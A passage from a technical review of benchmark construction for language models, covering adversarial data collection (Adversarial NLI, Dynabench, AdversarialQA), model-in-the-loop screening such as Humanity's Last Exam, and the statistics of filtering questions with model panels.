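| Test set | All of MultiNLI (393,000) | Random MultiNLI | AFLite survivors | Most ambiguous | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written diagnostics | 68.5 | 64.7 | 60.5 | 65.0 | 72.6 |
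| HANS | 78.1 | 71.2 | 73.7 | 74.9 | 89.4 |
| QNLI | 52.7 | 59.2 | 53.9 | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| Winograd NLI | 56.1 | 53.0 | 56.4 | 62.3 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions NLI | 62.3 | 62.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 64.0 |
| Adversarial NLI | 32.4 | 29.0 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 41.1 |
| FEVER-NLI (fact checking) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 68.0 | 67.4 | 70.6 |
| BIG-Bench NLI | 64.7 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 68.8 | 75.4 |

WANLI did best on every test except Natural Questions NLI, where it was practically level with the examples AFLite kept. Some of the exact figures are unstable. The main comparison lists 81.4% on QNLI and 85.2% on BIG-Bench NLI for the same training data. The general pattern also held for T5-base, a different type of network that had no part in building the dataset. Training it on WANLI instead of MultiNLI raised its accuracy by 10 points on HANS and 8 on Adversarial NLI.

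The gains seem to come more from the new examples than from selection, since training on the most ambiguous MultiNLI pairs worked only somewhat better than training on random ones and far worse than training on WANLI on most of the tests. Liu and colleagues could not afford to build other versions of the dataset, such as one without the variability filter, so nobody knows how much the filter contributed.

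WANLI is a harder test than its source, MultiNLI. RoBERTa trained on MultiNLI scored about 90% on MultiNLI's development set and 64.6% on WANLI's 5,000 test pairs. Training on WANLI raised the WANLI score only to 75.4%. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the researchers chose some labels at random and a model cannot predict those.

WANLI's artifacts are weaker than MultiNLI's in some ways, but it also has new ones. With the classes balanced and the training sets equally large, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI, so its advantage over chance was about half as large on WANLI. But a premise-only classifier scored 42.9% on WANLI, whereas on MultiNLI it would learn nothing because every premise appears with all three labels. Words such as "second" and "was" also predict the label in WANLI, for no obvious reason. The researchers suspect that the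 cause is GPT-3's instructions, which used different wording and examples for each label. GPT-3 also had trouble writing contradictions, which make up only 15% of the dataset.

### Selecting text compared with steering writers

DynaSent both selected sentences from reviews and had workers write sentences to fool a model. The current model erred on 47% of the selected sentences and only 19% of the written ones, though the writers faced a stronger model. Review sentences also have the advantage of being written for ordinary reasons, whereas people who write to fool a model soon settle into habits. Many DynaSent workers found that they could attribute an opinion to someone else and then deny it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong", and wrote dozens of sentences this way.

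Potts and colleagues reduced the problem by giving workers a real review sentence to edit. The edited sentences were longer than those written from scratch, had a more varied vocabulary and more closely resembled the naturally occurring sentences. The researchers used only edited sentences in the round 2 test set and used those written from scratch only for training.

Selection works only if the pool contains hard cases that can be recognised before labelling. Yelp's star ratings made this possible for DynaSent. VLEP had no comparable source because nobody publishes unlikely continuations of television scenes, so people had to write them. Machine-written text, as in WANLI, provides a large pool for such tasks at low cost, but the generator adds its own patterns.

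Writers can also get feedback on the artifacts themselves. *Real-Time Visual Feedback to Guide Benchmark Creation* (Arunkumar, Mishra et al., 2023) presents a tool that scores each new NLI example on seven properties, including repeated phrases, overlap between premise and hypothesis, and words typical of one label. It displays the results in traffic-light colours and can suggest replacement words. In a user study, artifact levels fell by 45.8%. The writers could see the scores they were supposed to improve, so this is weaker evidence than a lower partial-input baseline would be. Still, BERT's performance on the new examples fell by 31.3% and RoBERTa's by 22.5%, although the tool did not prompt writers to fool either model. Like Audit-Prune, the tool covers only properties that its designers thought to measure.

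### Safety and moderation datasets since 2025

Harmful posts are rare, so people who build moderation datasets have a practical reason to choose which posts annotators label. An earlier sample of 45,000 posts from Kenya contained only 17 cases of online violence against women. In *ALTO*, Zhang, Nyagwencha and colleagues (2026) collected about 19,000 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili from community tip lines and keyword searches, and had annotators label 3,022 of them.

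The posts were labelled in small batches. The first contained 50 or 100 posts per language, which a clustering algorithm chose for variety because no trained model existed yet. The second was chosen using both variety and a simple measure of uncertainty. From the third batch on, a language model fine-tuned on the labels so far supplied the uncertainty scores. About two thirds of the labelled posts came from the fourth batch or later.

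The researchers also used the early batches to correct their guidelines. After each of the first two, they discussed disagreements with the annotators and found, for example, that their definition did not cover men insulted with slurs for women. They changed the guidelines and had people relabel the earlier posts. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) reports a similar experience with ImageNet, where guidelines written in advance were insufficient and annotators had to go through the images again. If the seed labels follow an outdated definition, the selecting model learns that definition, and the builder may mistake differences between the old and new definitions for difficulty, as partly happened in DynaSent's first round.

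Zhang and colleagues divided every batch between training and test data, so the test set reflects the whole selection process. About 43% of its posts are harmful, compared with 7% in the existing datasets they assembled for comparison, and only 3% in the French part of those datasets. Perspective API, Google's moderation service, found 75% of the harmful French posts in ALTO and 77% of those in the comparison data. But its precision was 56% on ALTO and 4% on the comparison data, and its F1 score fell from 0.64 to 0.08. These figures imply that it flagged around half of the harmless posts in both datasets. Its behaviour had barely changed, but harmless posts were far more common in the comparison data. Building a test set by selection can therefore raise a moderation system's scores as well as make its task harder.

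*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) avoids this confusion by keeping random posts from the social network Bluesky separate from moderated posts and posts that came close to moderation. Two annotators disagreed on 31 of the random posts and used those disagreements to improve the guidelines before labelling the two harder subsets. They disagreed on 120 and 163 posts in those subsets, and a third annotator chose the final labels.

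Other recent pipelines skip the seed batch because capable models already exist. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026), three commercial language models relabelled conversations from nine safety datasets, and human experts decided the disputed ones. This saves a lot of work, but nobody reviews a conversation if all three models make the same mistake on it. *MinerU2.5-Pro* (2026) applies a similar rule to document parsing. Experts worked on 192,000 difficult samples on which several models had disagreed, correcting drafts by Gemini 3 Pro, which was not one of those models. These samples were used for training, not testing.

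The second phase can run without human annotators. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a safety classifier for images, was trained partly on pictures generated from prompts that its predecessor had misclassified. Gemini, a much larger model, determined which prompts counted as misclassified and also supplied the training labels. Omitting human annotators may be acceptable for training data, but a test set built this way would give models credit for agreeing with Gemini even when Gemini is wrong.

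## Writing examples against a live model

VLEP's writers had to revise a wrong answer if a model rejected it too easily. Adversarial writing goes further: annotators try to make a live model fail, and they see after every attempt whether they succeeded. This lets them probe the model and concentrate on whatever it gets wrong, which people who label preselected text cannot do.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

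*Adversarial NLI* describes an inference dataset built in three rounds. Each round is a cycle of four steps:

1. A worker on Mechanical Turk receives a passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis that fits the label but might mislead the model.
2. The model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability of each label. If the model chose the target label, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds. If the model was wrong, the worker explains why it might have failed.
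3. Two other people check each pair that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties. The researchers discard the pair if there is still no agreement.
4. The researchers train a new model on the new data together with older datasets, and use it as the selecting model in the next round.

In one example from round 1, the passage mentions the assassination of a Mexican journalist, and the hypothesis is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia". This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it "neutral". The writer guessed that the model had not recognised the phrase "laid waste".

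The test sets contain only confirmed errors. The training sets also contain the attempts that the model labelled correctly, which nobody checked.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting model | One BERT-Large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
| Its training data | SNLI and MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER (fact checking) and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
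| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Attempts that fooled the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Attempts that checkers confirmed as errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Mean time per confirmed error | 199 s | 355 s | 284 s |

Checkers confirmed only about half of the apparent errors, so the third step is essential. The confirmed error rate fell by more than half after round 1. It rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of passage, but on Wikipedia passages alone it fell further, to 6.9%.

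The researchers also trained RoBERTa on all the data, once with the full input and once with the hypothesis alone. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Test set | Hypothesis only | Full input |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 71.4 | 92.6 |
| MultiNLI matched (development set) | 60.2 | 91.0 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 1 | 49.7 | 73.8 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 2 | 46.3 | 48.9 |
| Adversarial NLI, round 3 | 42.8 | 44.4 |

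The hypotheses reveal less about the labels than they do in the older datasets, but the hypothesis-only baseline is still 10 to 16 points above chance. A hypothesis-only model trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI scored between 29% and 33% on the three rounds, no better than chance, so the remaining clues are mostly different from the artifacts in those datasets.

In rounds 2 and 3, adding the passage improved the score by less than three points. Poor training data is an unlikely explanation, because a RoBERTa trained only on Adversarial NLI learned the task well enough to score 86.3% on MultiNLI. The researchers conclude that the tests were too difficult for the models of 2019. If so, a score of 44% on round 3 barely measured how well a model could draw inferences.

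Current models do much better. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on a sample of the items without training them on the task. Averaged over the three rounds, Grok 4.7 scored 77.9%, Qwen3.8-27B 75.2% and GPT-4o 71.4%. The lowest score was 51.4%, for OLMo 3 7B. They did not test the leading models of late 2026 from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which would probably score higher.

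They then deleted every noun from the test items. The seven models that answer without first reasoning kept 36–70% of their advantage over chance on MultiNLI, but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI. Doing well without the words that carry the content is therefore harder on Adversarial NLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before answering, kept similar shares on both, with 43% on MultiNLI and 38% on Adversarial NLI.

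### The accidents of one training run

The BERT model used in round 1 scored 0% on the round 1 test, because the test consists of its own errors. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, scored 47.6%. RoBERTa is a stronger model, but part of the difference may be luck, since any single model gets some questions wrong by chance.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) measured how much luck contributes. The task was reading comprehension, where the model answers a question by marking a stretch of text in a passage. The three selecting models were BiDAF, an older type of network, and the stronger BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. All three were trained on SQuAD, a large collection of such questions. Workers wrote 12,000 questions against each model to create the AdversarialQA dataset.

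A question counted as beating the model if the word-overlap F1 between the model's answer and the writer's was 40% or less. For example, "New York" and "New York City" have an F1 of 80%, so a question with those two answers would not count.

The researchers then retrained each model ten times on the same SQuAD data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the examples. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the recorded one:

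| | BiDAF | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match on SQuAD | 65.5 | 82.7 | 86.9 |
| Share of written questions that beat the model | 59.4 | 47.1 | 44.0 |
| Exact match of the model used, on its own test questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Exact match after retraining, same questions | 11.6 | 18.9 | 16.1 |
| Exact match of people, same questions | 62.6 | 63.9 | 58.7 |

The retrained models scored higher without having learned anything new, because the questions had been selected for the errors of one training run, some of which were due to chance. Suppose writers submit 100 questions. Every run of the model fails on 60 of them and has an even chance of answering each of the other 40. The live model fails on the 60 and on about 20 of the 40, so about 80 questions enter the dataset. A new run then answers about 10 of the 80, or 12.5%, although it is no better than the old one.

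The selecting model scores zero because of the selection rule, so a retrained model is a fairer baseline for judging progress. Still, the retrained models also failed on more than 80% of the questions, so most of the questions reflect weaknesses that come from the architecture or from SQuAD.

Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several models at once, so that the dataset depends less on any one of them. Adversarial NLI had already done this in rounds 2 and 3, using a model picked at random for each attempt from several RoBERTa models that differed only in random seed. These models scored about 20% on the tests they had helped to create, which is well below chance, so the people writing the examples had found weaknesses that the models shared. A test built with models that differ only in seed can therefore still be unfairly hard for one type of model.

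The strength of the selecting model also matters. Questions that RoBERTa got wrong were harder for people than those that BiDAF got wrong. Questions written against a weak model also lose their difficulty for newer models sooner. By 2021, a question-answering model based on ELECTRA, another pretrained network, reached an F1 of 77.6 on the BiDAF questions, close to the 78.5 that people scored. On the RoBERTa questions, it reached 63.2, compared with 73.7 for people.

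### Dynabench and the case for moving benchmarks

Kiela and colleagues designed Dynabench so that tests can be replaced when they stop being useful. A task on the platform has no final test set. Researchers put their best models on a web page where people try to fool them, and a new round begins once the models have improved. The page shows the model's probabilities and can show how much each word contributed to the prediction.

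Proponents give two main reasons for writing examples against a live model. First, fixed benchmarks saturate quickly. GLUE, a popular collection of language tasks, saturated within a year. Second, for systems in critical uses, worst-case performance matters more than the average performance that an ordinary test set measures.

The platform opened with four tasks: inference, question answering, sentiment analysis (including DynaSent) and hate speech. Confirmed model errors made up 33% to 44% of the examples, but the figures are not comparable across tasks because the models and interfaces differed. The hate speech project hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. For about half of the entries after round 1, the analysts also wrote a slightly changed version with the opposite label. This makes it harder for a model to rely on a few telltale words, because both versions contain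 most of them.

Kiela and colleagues respond to several objections to this approach. Because writers may drift towards unnatural text, they recommend mixing in examples collected without a model. Writers may also focus so much on the latest model's weaknesses that later models fail at things earlier ones had learned, so Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on all previous rounds and on good fixed tests. Examples can also cost more to collect. An example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with about $0.50 for a checked example in SNLI and $0.64 in MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues consider the extra cost worthwhile if the benchmark lasts longer.

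The objection that scores from changing test sets can't be compared is harder to answer. One reply is that machine translation competitions have long used new test sets every year. New test sets can rank models within a round, but they can't measure progress across several rounds. The error rate cannot fully replace a stable score, because it also depends on the writers' skill, their pay and the passages, as the third round of Adversarial NLI showed.

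Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe their own work as annotators. All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing, and together they wrote 100 questions for a Dynabench competition. They counted 45 successes, each of which took a person working alone about 26 minutes. In ten more cases the model was wrong, but the platform counted its answer as right because of the 40% overlap rule. In one of these, the model gave "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" as what a film producer was working on, but according to the passage he was working on a sequel to it.

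The annotators began to exploit the model's tendency to give short answers, for example by asking for the "full location" of a plot. They also found many of their successful questions unnatural. Like the DynaSent workers, they had an incentive to repeat whatever worked.

### Two controlled experiments

Adversarial NLI and AdversarialQA can't show whether writing against a live model improves the data, because neither project had comparable people write about the same passages without a model. Two later studies made that comparison. Both judged the examples by how well models trained on them performed, and they seem to reach opposite conclusions.

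*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions with no model. Each group wrote about 50,000 questions on the same 10,000 Wikipedia extracts. Workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions on an extract, plus $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay by fooling it all five times.

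The researchers then built training sets of equal size. For each extract, they took the questions that had fooled the model, the same number of adversarial questions chosen at random, and the same number of ordinary ones. These are the exact-match scores of RoBERTa after training on about 11,300 questions from the BERT comparison. The last column averages its scores on twelve other question-answering datasets:

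| Training questions | AdversarialQA, BiDAF | AdversarialQA, BERT | AdversarialQA, RoBERTa | Twelve other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.0 | 20.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Adversarial, random choice | 48.0 | 31.3 | 21.3 | 42.6 |
| Adversarial, only those that fooled BERT | 46.3 | 30.2 | 21.9 | 38.0 |

Training on adversarial questions clearly helped RoBERTa on adversarial tests but not elsewhere. The main exception was DROP, whose builders had also used a live model. For BERT, training on ordinary questions gave significantly better results on nine of the twelve datasets. When ELECTRA was both the selecting model and the trained model, adversarial questions gave no advantage even on AdversarialQA.

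The table also separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. A random sample of the adversarial questions gave about the same gains as the successful ones and lowered scores on the other datasets by only 1.3 points, compared with 5.9 points for the successful ones. One likely reason is that the successful set had fewer questions of common kinds. In development sets of 1,130 questions, the ordinary set had 148 that began with "when", the random adversarial set had 103, and the successful set had 50. BERT was probably good at dates, so questions about them rarely fooled it.

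In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) studied the effect of many more rounds. They kept this affordable by using only ten passages and two labels, entailed or not entailed. Three groups of workers each wrote 550 hypotheses per round for 20 rounds. One group worked without a model, one with a fixed RoBERTa model, and one with a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round. At least three people checked each example, which left about 7,000 per group.

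Eight researchers wrote the main test, 1,000 hypotheses about the same ten passages, without using a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, training on the data written against the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy. That meant 26% fewer errors than with ordinary data, which implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. An adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but by the end fewer of them gave better results.

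The researchers also measured the variety of the hypotheses and looked for two known artifacts:

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Mean length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Accuracy of a hypothesis-only model | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Share entailed when over 90% of the words also occur in the passage | 54.2% | 49.2% | 47.3% |

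The drop in hypothesis-only accuracy partly reflects the labels, which were less balanced in the ordinary data. Always guessing "not entailed" would be right about 58.5% of the time there and 54.6% in the data from the retrained model. The baseline beat this guess by about 17 points in the ordinary data and 15 in the retrained model's data. The evidence on word overlap is stronger. With the retrained model, hypotheses that mostly repeated the passage were entailed 47.3% of the time, close to the 45.4% for all hypotheses. In the ordinary data, the figures were 54.2% and 41.5%.

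The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, partly because they ran different numbers of rounds. Kaushik and colleagues ran only one, and in the other study ordinary data was also ahead at first. Retraining the model explains at most part of the later gain over ordinary data, since 20 rounds against the fixed model also produced better results than ordinary data.

Coverage probably matters more. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 examples per passage, enough for ordinary writers to start repeating themselves, so an incentive to find something new helped. The question-answering data had only about three questions per extract, spread over thousands of extracts, so adversarial writing mainly changed which questions people asked. Wallace and colleagues also trained on all the verified examples, including those that had not fooled the model, which avoided the choice that did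 the most harm in the other study.

The two studies also used different tests. The expert test had new writers but used the same ten passages as the training data. On HANS and MultiNLI's mismatched test, which use other sentences, models trained on the three kinds of data were about equally accurate. Adversarial writing can cover a narrow domain more thoroughly, but neither study found that it reliably produces models that handle new domains better.

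### Writing assistants

Writers rarely fool the selecting model once it becomes good enough. Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021), in *Models in the Loop*, gave writers an assistant, a text generator called BART. The writer highlights an answer in the passage, and the assistant suggests a question. The writer can accept it, edit it, ignore it or ask for another. In some versions the assistant also suggests the answer.

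The researchers compared 20 settings with 2,000 examples each. They varied the assistant's training data and how it chose among its suggestions. It could offer the question it considered most probable, the one on which the selecting model's answer was furthest from the intended one, or the one on which that model was least confident. Three of the settings show the main results. The last two columns are F1 scores of an ELECTRA model trained on the data, and MRQA is a collection of other question-answering datasets:

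| Setting | Median time per question | Questions that fooled the model | Time per confirmed success | AdversarialQA, BERT | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary writing, no assistant | 57 s | 0.6% | 192 min | 28.3 | 52.0 |
| Adversarial writing, no assistant | 62 s | 1.9% | 81 min | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Adversarial writing with suggested answers and the questions most likely to fool the model | 44 s | 9.5% | 11 min | 36.2 | 55.2 |

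In the third setting, the assistant had trained on AdversarialQA. With its help, writers succeeded about five times as often, and the time per success fell from 81 minutes to 11. The assistant also improved the data for the harder parts of AdversarialQA, but no assisted setting matched unassisted adversarial writing on MRQA. The assistant may have narrowed the range of questions, just as GPT-3 left its own patterns in WANLI.

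The unassisted results also bear on the earlier disagreement, because adversarial writing beat ordinary writing on MRQA by almost seven points, whereas Kaushik and colleagues had found ordinary questions better on most of the same collection. The training sets were much smaller this time, and the researchers kept all valid questions, of which fewer than 2% had fooled the model. The improvement must therefore come almost entirely from how people write when they try to fool a model, which fits the finding that trying matters more than succeeding.

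*VAULT* (2025) replaces the human writers with Llama 4 Scout, which writes hypotheses meant to fool a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI. A panel of three language models then checks the labels. This removes most of the cost of adversarial writing, but no human checks the examples. In Adversarial NLI, human checkers rejected about half of the apparent model errors.

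## Screening questions with prompted language models

Adversarial NLI and DynaSent needed a newly trained selecting model for each round. General language models can now attempt almost any new question without further training, and many benchmark builders therefore skip this step. They prompt several existing models with each candidate question, compare the answers with the recorded one, and keep the question if at least a set number of models get it wrong.

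Such a screen removes different items depending on what the panel is given. In a full-input screen, the models are given everything a test-taker would have, and the builder keeps the items they get wrong, which makes the test harder. In a partial-input screen, the builder withholds the image, the video or the question and discards the items that the models still get right, which targets shortcuts. This is the partial-input baseline from NLI, applied to one item at a time and without training. The two screens can give opposite results for the same item. "What colour is the car?" passes a screen without the video, because the models can only guess, but a screen with the video would reject it as too easy.

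### How Humanity's Last Exam admitted questions

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known benchmark built with a full-input screen. Its public set has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company, started it because leading models were scoring over 90% on MMLU, an older benchmark of exam questions. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship for anyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, most of them academics or holders of graduate degrees.

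About three quarters of the questions require an exact short answer, and the rest offer at least five options. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, describe the admission process:

1. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1) attempted each question. If it had no image, o1-mini and o1-preview attempted it too.
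2. An exact-answer question had to defeat every model. A multiple-choice question could survive one right answer, since that might be a lucky guess.
3. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field gave each surviving question one to three reviews and helped the contributor improve it.
4. Organisers and expert reviewers approved the final selection.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed the panel. Expert review reduced these to 6,000 candidates, which the organisers used to create the public set and a private one. They keep the private set to check whether models have been fitted to the public questions.

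The article also gives a second version of the multiple-choice rule, which requires the models to do worse on average than random guessing. With five options, guessing would score 20%. The two versions give the same result for six models, because one right answer in six is below 20%. Only four models attempted image questions, so one right answer is 25%, and the question would pass the first version but fail the second.

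Questions with wrong recorded answers also pass the panel. Reviewers could miss these errors because the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full. A later audit estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers.

After release, the organisers used another screen to find questions that were merely obscure. They ran models with and without web search, and checked by hand any question that a model answered correctly only with search. They removed the ones that were easy to look up, and leading models' scores stayed about the same. A builder learns more from this comparison than from a single failure, because it suggests why a question was hard.

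### How long the difficulty lasted

These are the scores on HLE that the organisers report:

| Model | On the screening panel | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No | 25.3% |

The models at release were also badly calibrated: their stated confidence did not match how often they were right. GPT-4o's calibration error was 89%. The screen probably accounts for part of this. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions and gets 80 right. The screen removes those 80, so a model that was well calibrated on the full set is 80% confident and always wrong on the 20 that remain.

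In *Humanity's Last Exam*, the preprint that introduced the benchmark, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wrote that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests commercial models, reported that by October 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64% on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. These scores are not comparable with the older ones, because refining a benchmark can raise scores even if the models haven't improved, for instance by removing questions with wrong answers. But the leading models clearly now answer many questions of a kind that the whole panel got wrong less than two years earlier.

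Reasoning questions lost their difficulty faster than knowledge questions. On HLE-Diamond, which has equal numbers of both, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 78% on the reasoning questions, but 58% and 50% on the knowledge questions.

Artificial Analysis' methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original HLE among its legacy evaluations. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes HLE-Rolling, a continually updated version in which some harder questions from the held-out set have replaced easy ones. This repeats the screening as models improve. As with Dynabench, the test stays hard but is no longer a fixed standard for comparing models over time.

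### Removing only what every model solves

HLE kept questions that nearly every model failed. A benchmark builder can instead drop only the questions that all models reliably answer correctly. This makes a test harder without tying it so closely to the failures of particular models.

Artificial Analysis screened CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, by removing the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. A single error in 35 attempts was therefore enough to keep a question. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61%. If both would also solve the 30 that were removed, these scores correspond to 84% and 78% on the full set. The screen would have widened the gap from 6 points to 11 without changing any answers. The wider gap is not stronger evidence that one model is better, since the removed questions didn't separate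 the two.

The company also revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge and of how often models make up an answer. It removed questions that were saturated or that it had made public, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or wrong. Opus 5.5 leads the new version with an index score of 48. Models scored only 2 points lower on average than on the old version, with a median drop of 0.6. Because the company made all these changes at once, we can't tell from the drop how much harder the screening alone made the test.

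*Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 2026, applies the same kind of rule to tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave each candidate prompt to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one model made an error. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was simple and familiar, and that a failure would be surprising. This left 321 seed prompts, and the finished benchmark has 544 prompts in families of four close variants.

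With 20 attempts per prompt, this rule keeps many tasks that models have almost mastered, which suits a benchmark meant to measure reliability. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of failing, the rule keeps the prompt with probability 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. Accordingly, the best five models score 96–98% on single attempts. Their average falls to 85.8% when a model must answer correctly on every repetition and every variant in a family. Because the screening removed tasks on which the panel made no errors, these figures overstate how often models fail at simple tasks in general.

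### Screening without the image or the video

As the first section described, GPT-4o answered about half of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. Builders of newer visual benchmarks use the same blind test to reject individual questions, and Brown and colleagues describe two examples. MMStar's builders excluded candidate questions that language models answered correctly without the image, then chose the final set by hand. MMMU-Pro's builders began by removing the MMMU questions that text-only models answered correctly.

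ExAct tests whether models understand skilled physical activity, such as playing the violin, repairing a bicycle or shooting a basketball. Each of its 3,521 items has a short video and five comments on the performance, and the model must pick the one that fits. In *EXACT*, Yi, Pan and colleagues (2025) started with spoken comments by expert coaches, then had GPT-4o turn each one into a concise statement and write four wrong alternatives. A wrong alternative might replace a three-point shot with a layup, or attribute an off-balance shot to the player's untucked jersey.

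Both kinds of alternative can give away the answer. Hardly anyone needs the video to reject the explanation about the jersey. When the wrong comments are light edits of the right one, the original may be the comment that shares the most wording with the others. Yi and colleagues therefore filtered the items in three steps:

1. They required each wrong comment to be 80–120% as long as the right one, and to differ from it by no more than eight words.
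2. They showed several language models only the five comments and asked which best matched the video. They dropped the item if more than 20% of the models chose the right comment.
3. They had experts in each activity watch the video and answer the question. The experts then checked that the right comment was visibly true, that no other comment was also true, and that the wording had no faults.

The third step checks whether a comment meant as a wrong answer happens to be true of the video, which would give the item two right answers. A blind screen can't detect this because its models never see the video.

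With the video, GPT-4o scored 44.7% on the finished benchmark, people without special training scored 61.9%, and experts scored 82.0%; chance is 20%. Screening can reduce the number of questions solvable from the text alone, but it doesn't ensure that the remaining questions are hard. Their difficulty comes from the expert knowledge they require and the close alternative answers.

The 20% threshold matches chance, but how strict it is depends on the number of models. With four models, one right answer is 25% and removes the item, so random guessing would remove 59% of items that contain no clue. With five models, one right answer is exactly 20% and the item stays, so random guessing would remove only 26% of such items.

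### What an untrained panel misses

A panel of prompted models finds the questions those models can already answer. A hypothesis-only classifier or AFLite learns from the benchmark's examples, so it can find patterns that nobody would know in advance.

Brown and colleagues give examples of both kinds of shortcut. "How tall is the refrigerator?" can be answered without the video because refrigerators come in standard sizes, which a prompted model has probably learned. In CV-Bench, a test of visual understanding, some questions ask which of two objects is closer to the camera. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 such questions that include them, while a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that include one. A model would not predict this pattern from general knowledge, but it could learn the pattern by training on questions from the same source.

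They compared the two approaches by running Qwen2-7B, a small language model, without images or video. They first prompted it, then trained it on part of each test set and scored it on the rest. The figures are the average probability, in per cent, that it gave to the right option:

| | Prompted only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| VSI-Bench, multiple-choice questions | 25.5 | 39.1 |

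The prompted model scored close to 25% on both benchmarks, so both would have passed a screen based on its score. After training, its score rose much more on VSI-Bench, whose questions come from templates. A blind panel is thus a reasonable first check for questions written individually, but a poor one for questions generated in bulk.

Screening can even add a pattern that training would reveal. Suppose every model on a blind panel picks the longest of five options when it has no better basis for choosing. The builder drops the questions where this works, so the longest option is always wrong in those that remain. A model that learns to avoid it can guess among the other four, which raises its expected score from 20% to 25%. The panel would not detect this pattern, because its models still pick the longest option.

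The result of a blind screen also goes out of date as language models improve. On MMMU, Brown and colleagues found that blind scores rose with the size of the language model. A model stronger than those on the panel may be able to answer questions that the panel could not.

### Chance in a small panel

A model that can't work out the answer to a multiple-choice question will sometimes pick it by chance. With five options, a random pick is wrong with probability 0.8, and three independent picks are all wrong with probability 0.8³ = 0.512. A benchmark builder who keeps only the questions that all three models get wrong will therefore discard about half of the questions that none of them can solve. In a blind screen, the same rule discards about half of the items that contain no clue to the answer.

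The rule also lets some unwanted questions through. If each model has an even chance of answering correctly, because it partly knows the material or has found a clue, all three still fail with probability 0.5³ = 0.125. A builder can reduce both kinds of error by running twelve attempts and keeping the question if at most three are right. Allowing one right answer in only three attempts saves more of the good questions but lets through far more of the unwanted ones:

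| Rule for keeping a five-option question | Kept if models guess | Kept if each attempt has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts, none right | 51% | 13% |
| Three attempts, at most one right | 90% | 50% |
| Twelve attempts, at most three right | 79% | 7% |

These figures assume independent attempts. But a model may tend to pick the same option whenever it guesses, and different models may make the same errors. Twelve attempts then provide less information than the table suggests. Shuffling the options between attempts reduces the effect of a model's preference for one position, but doesn't correct for errors that models share.

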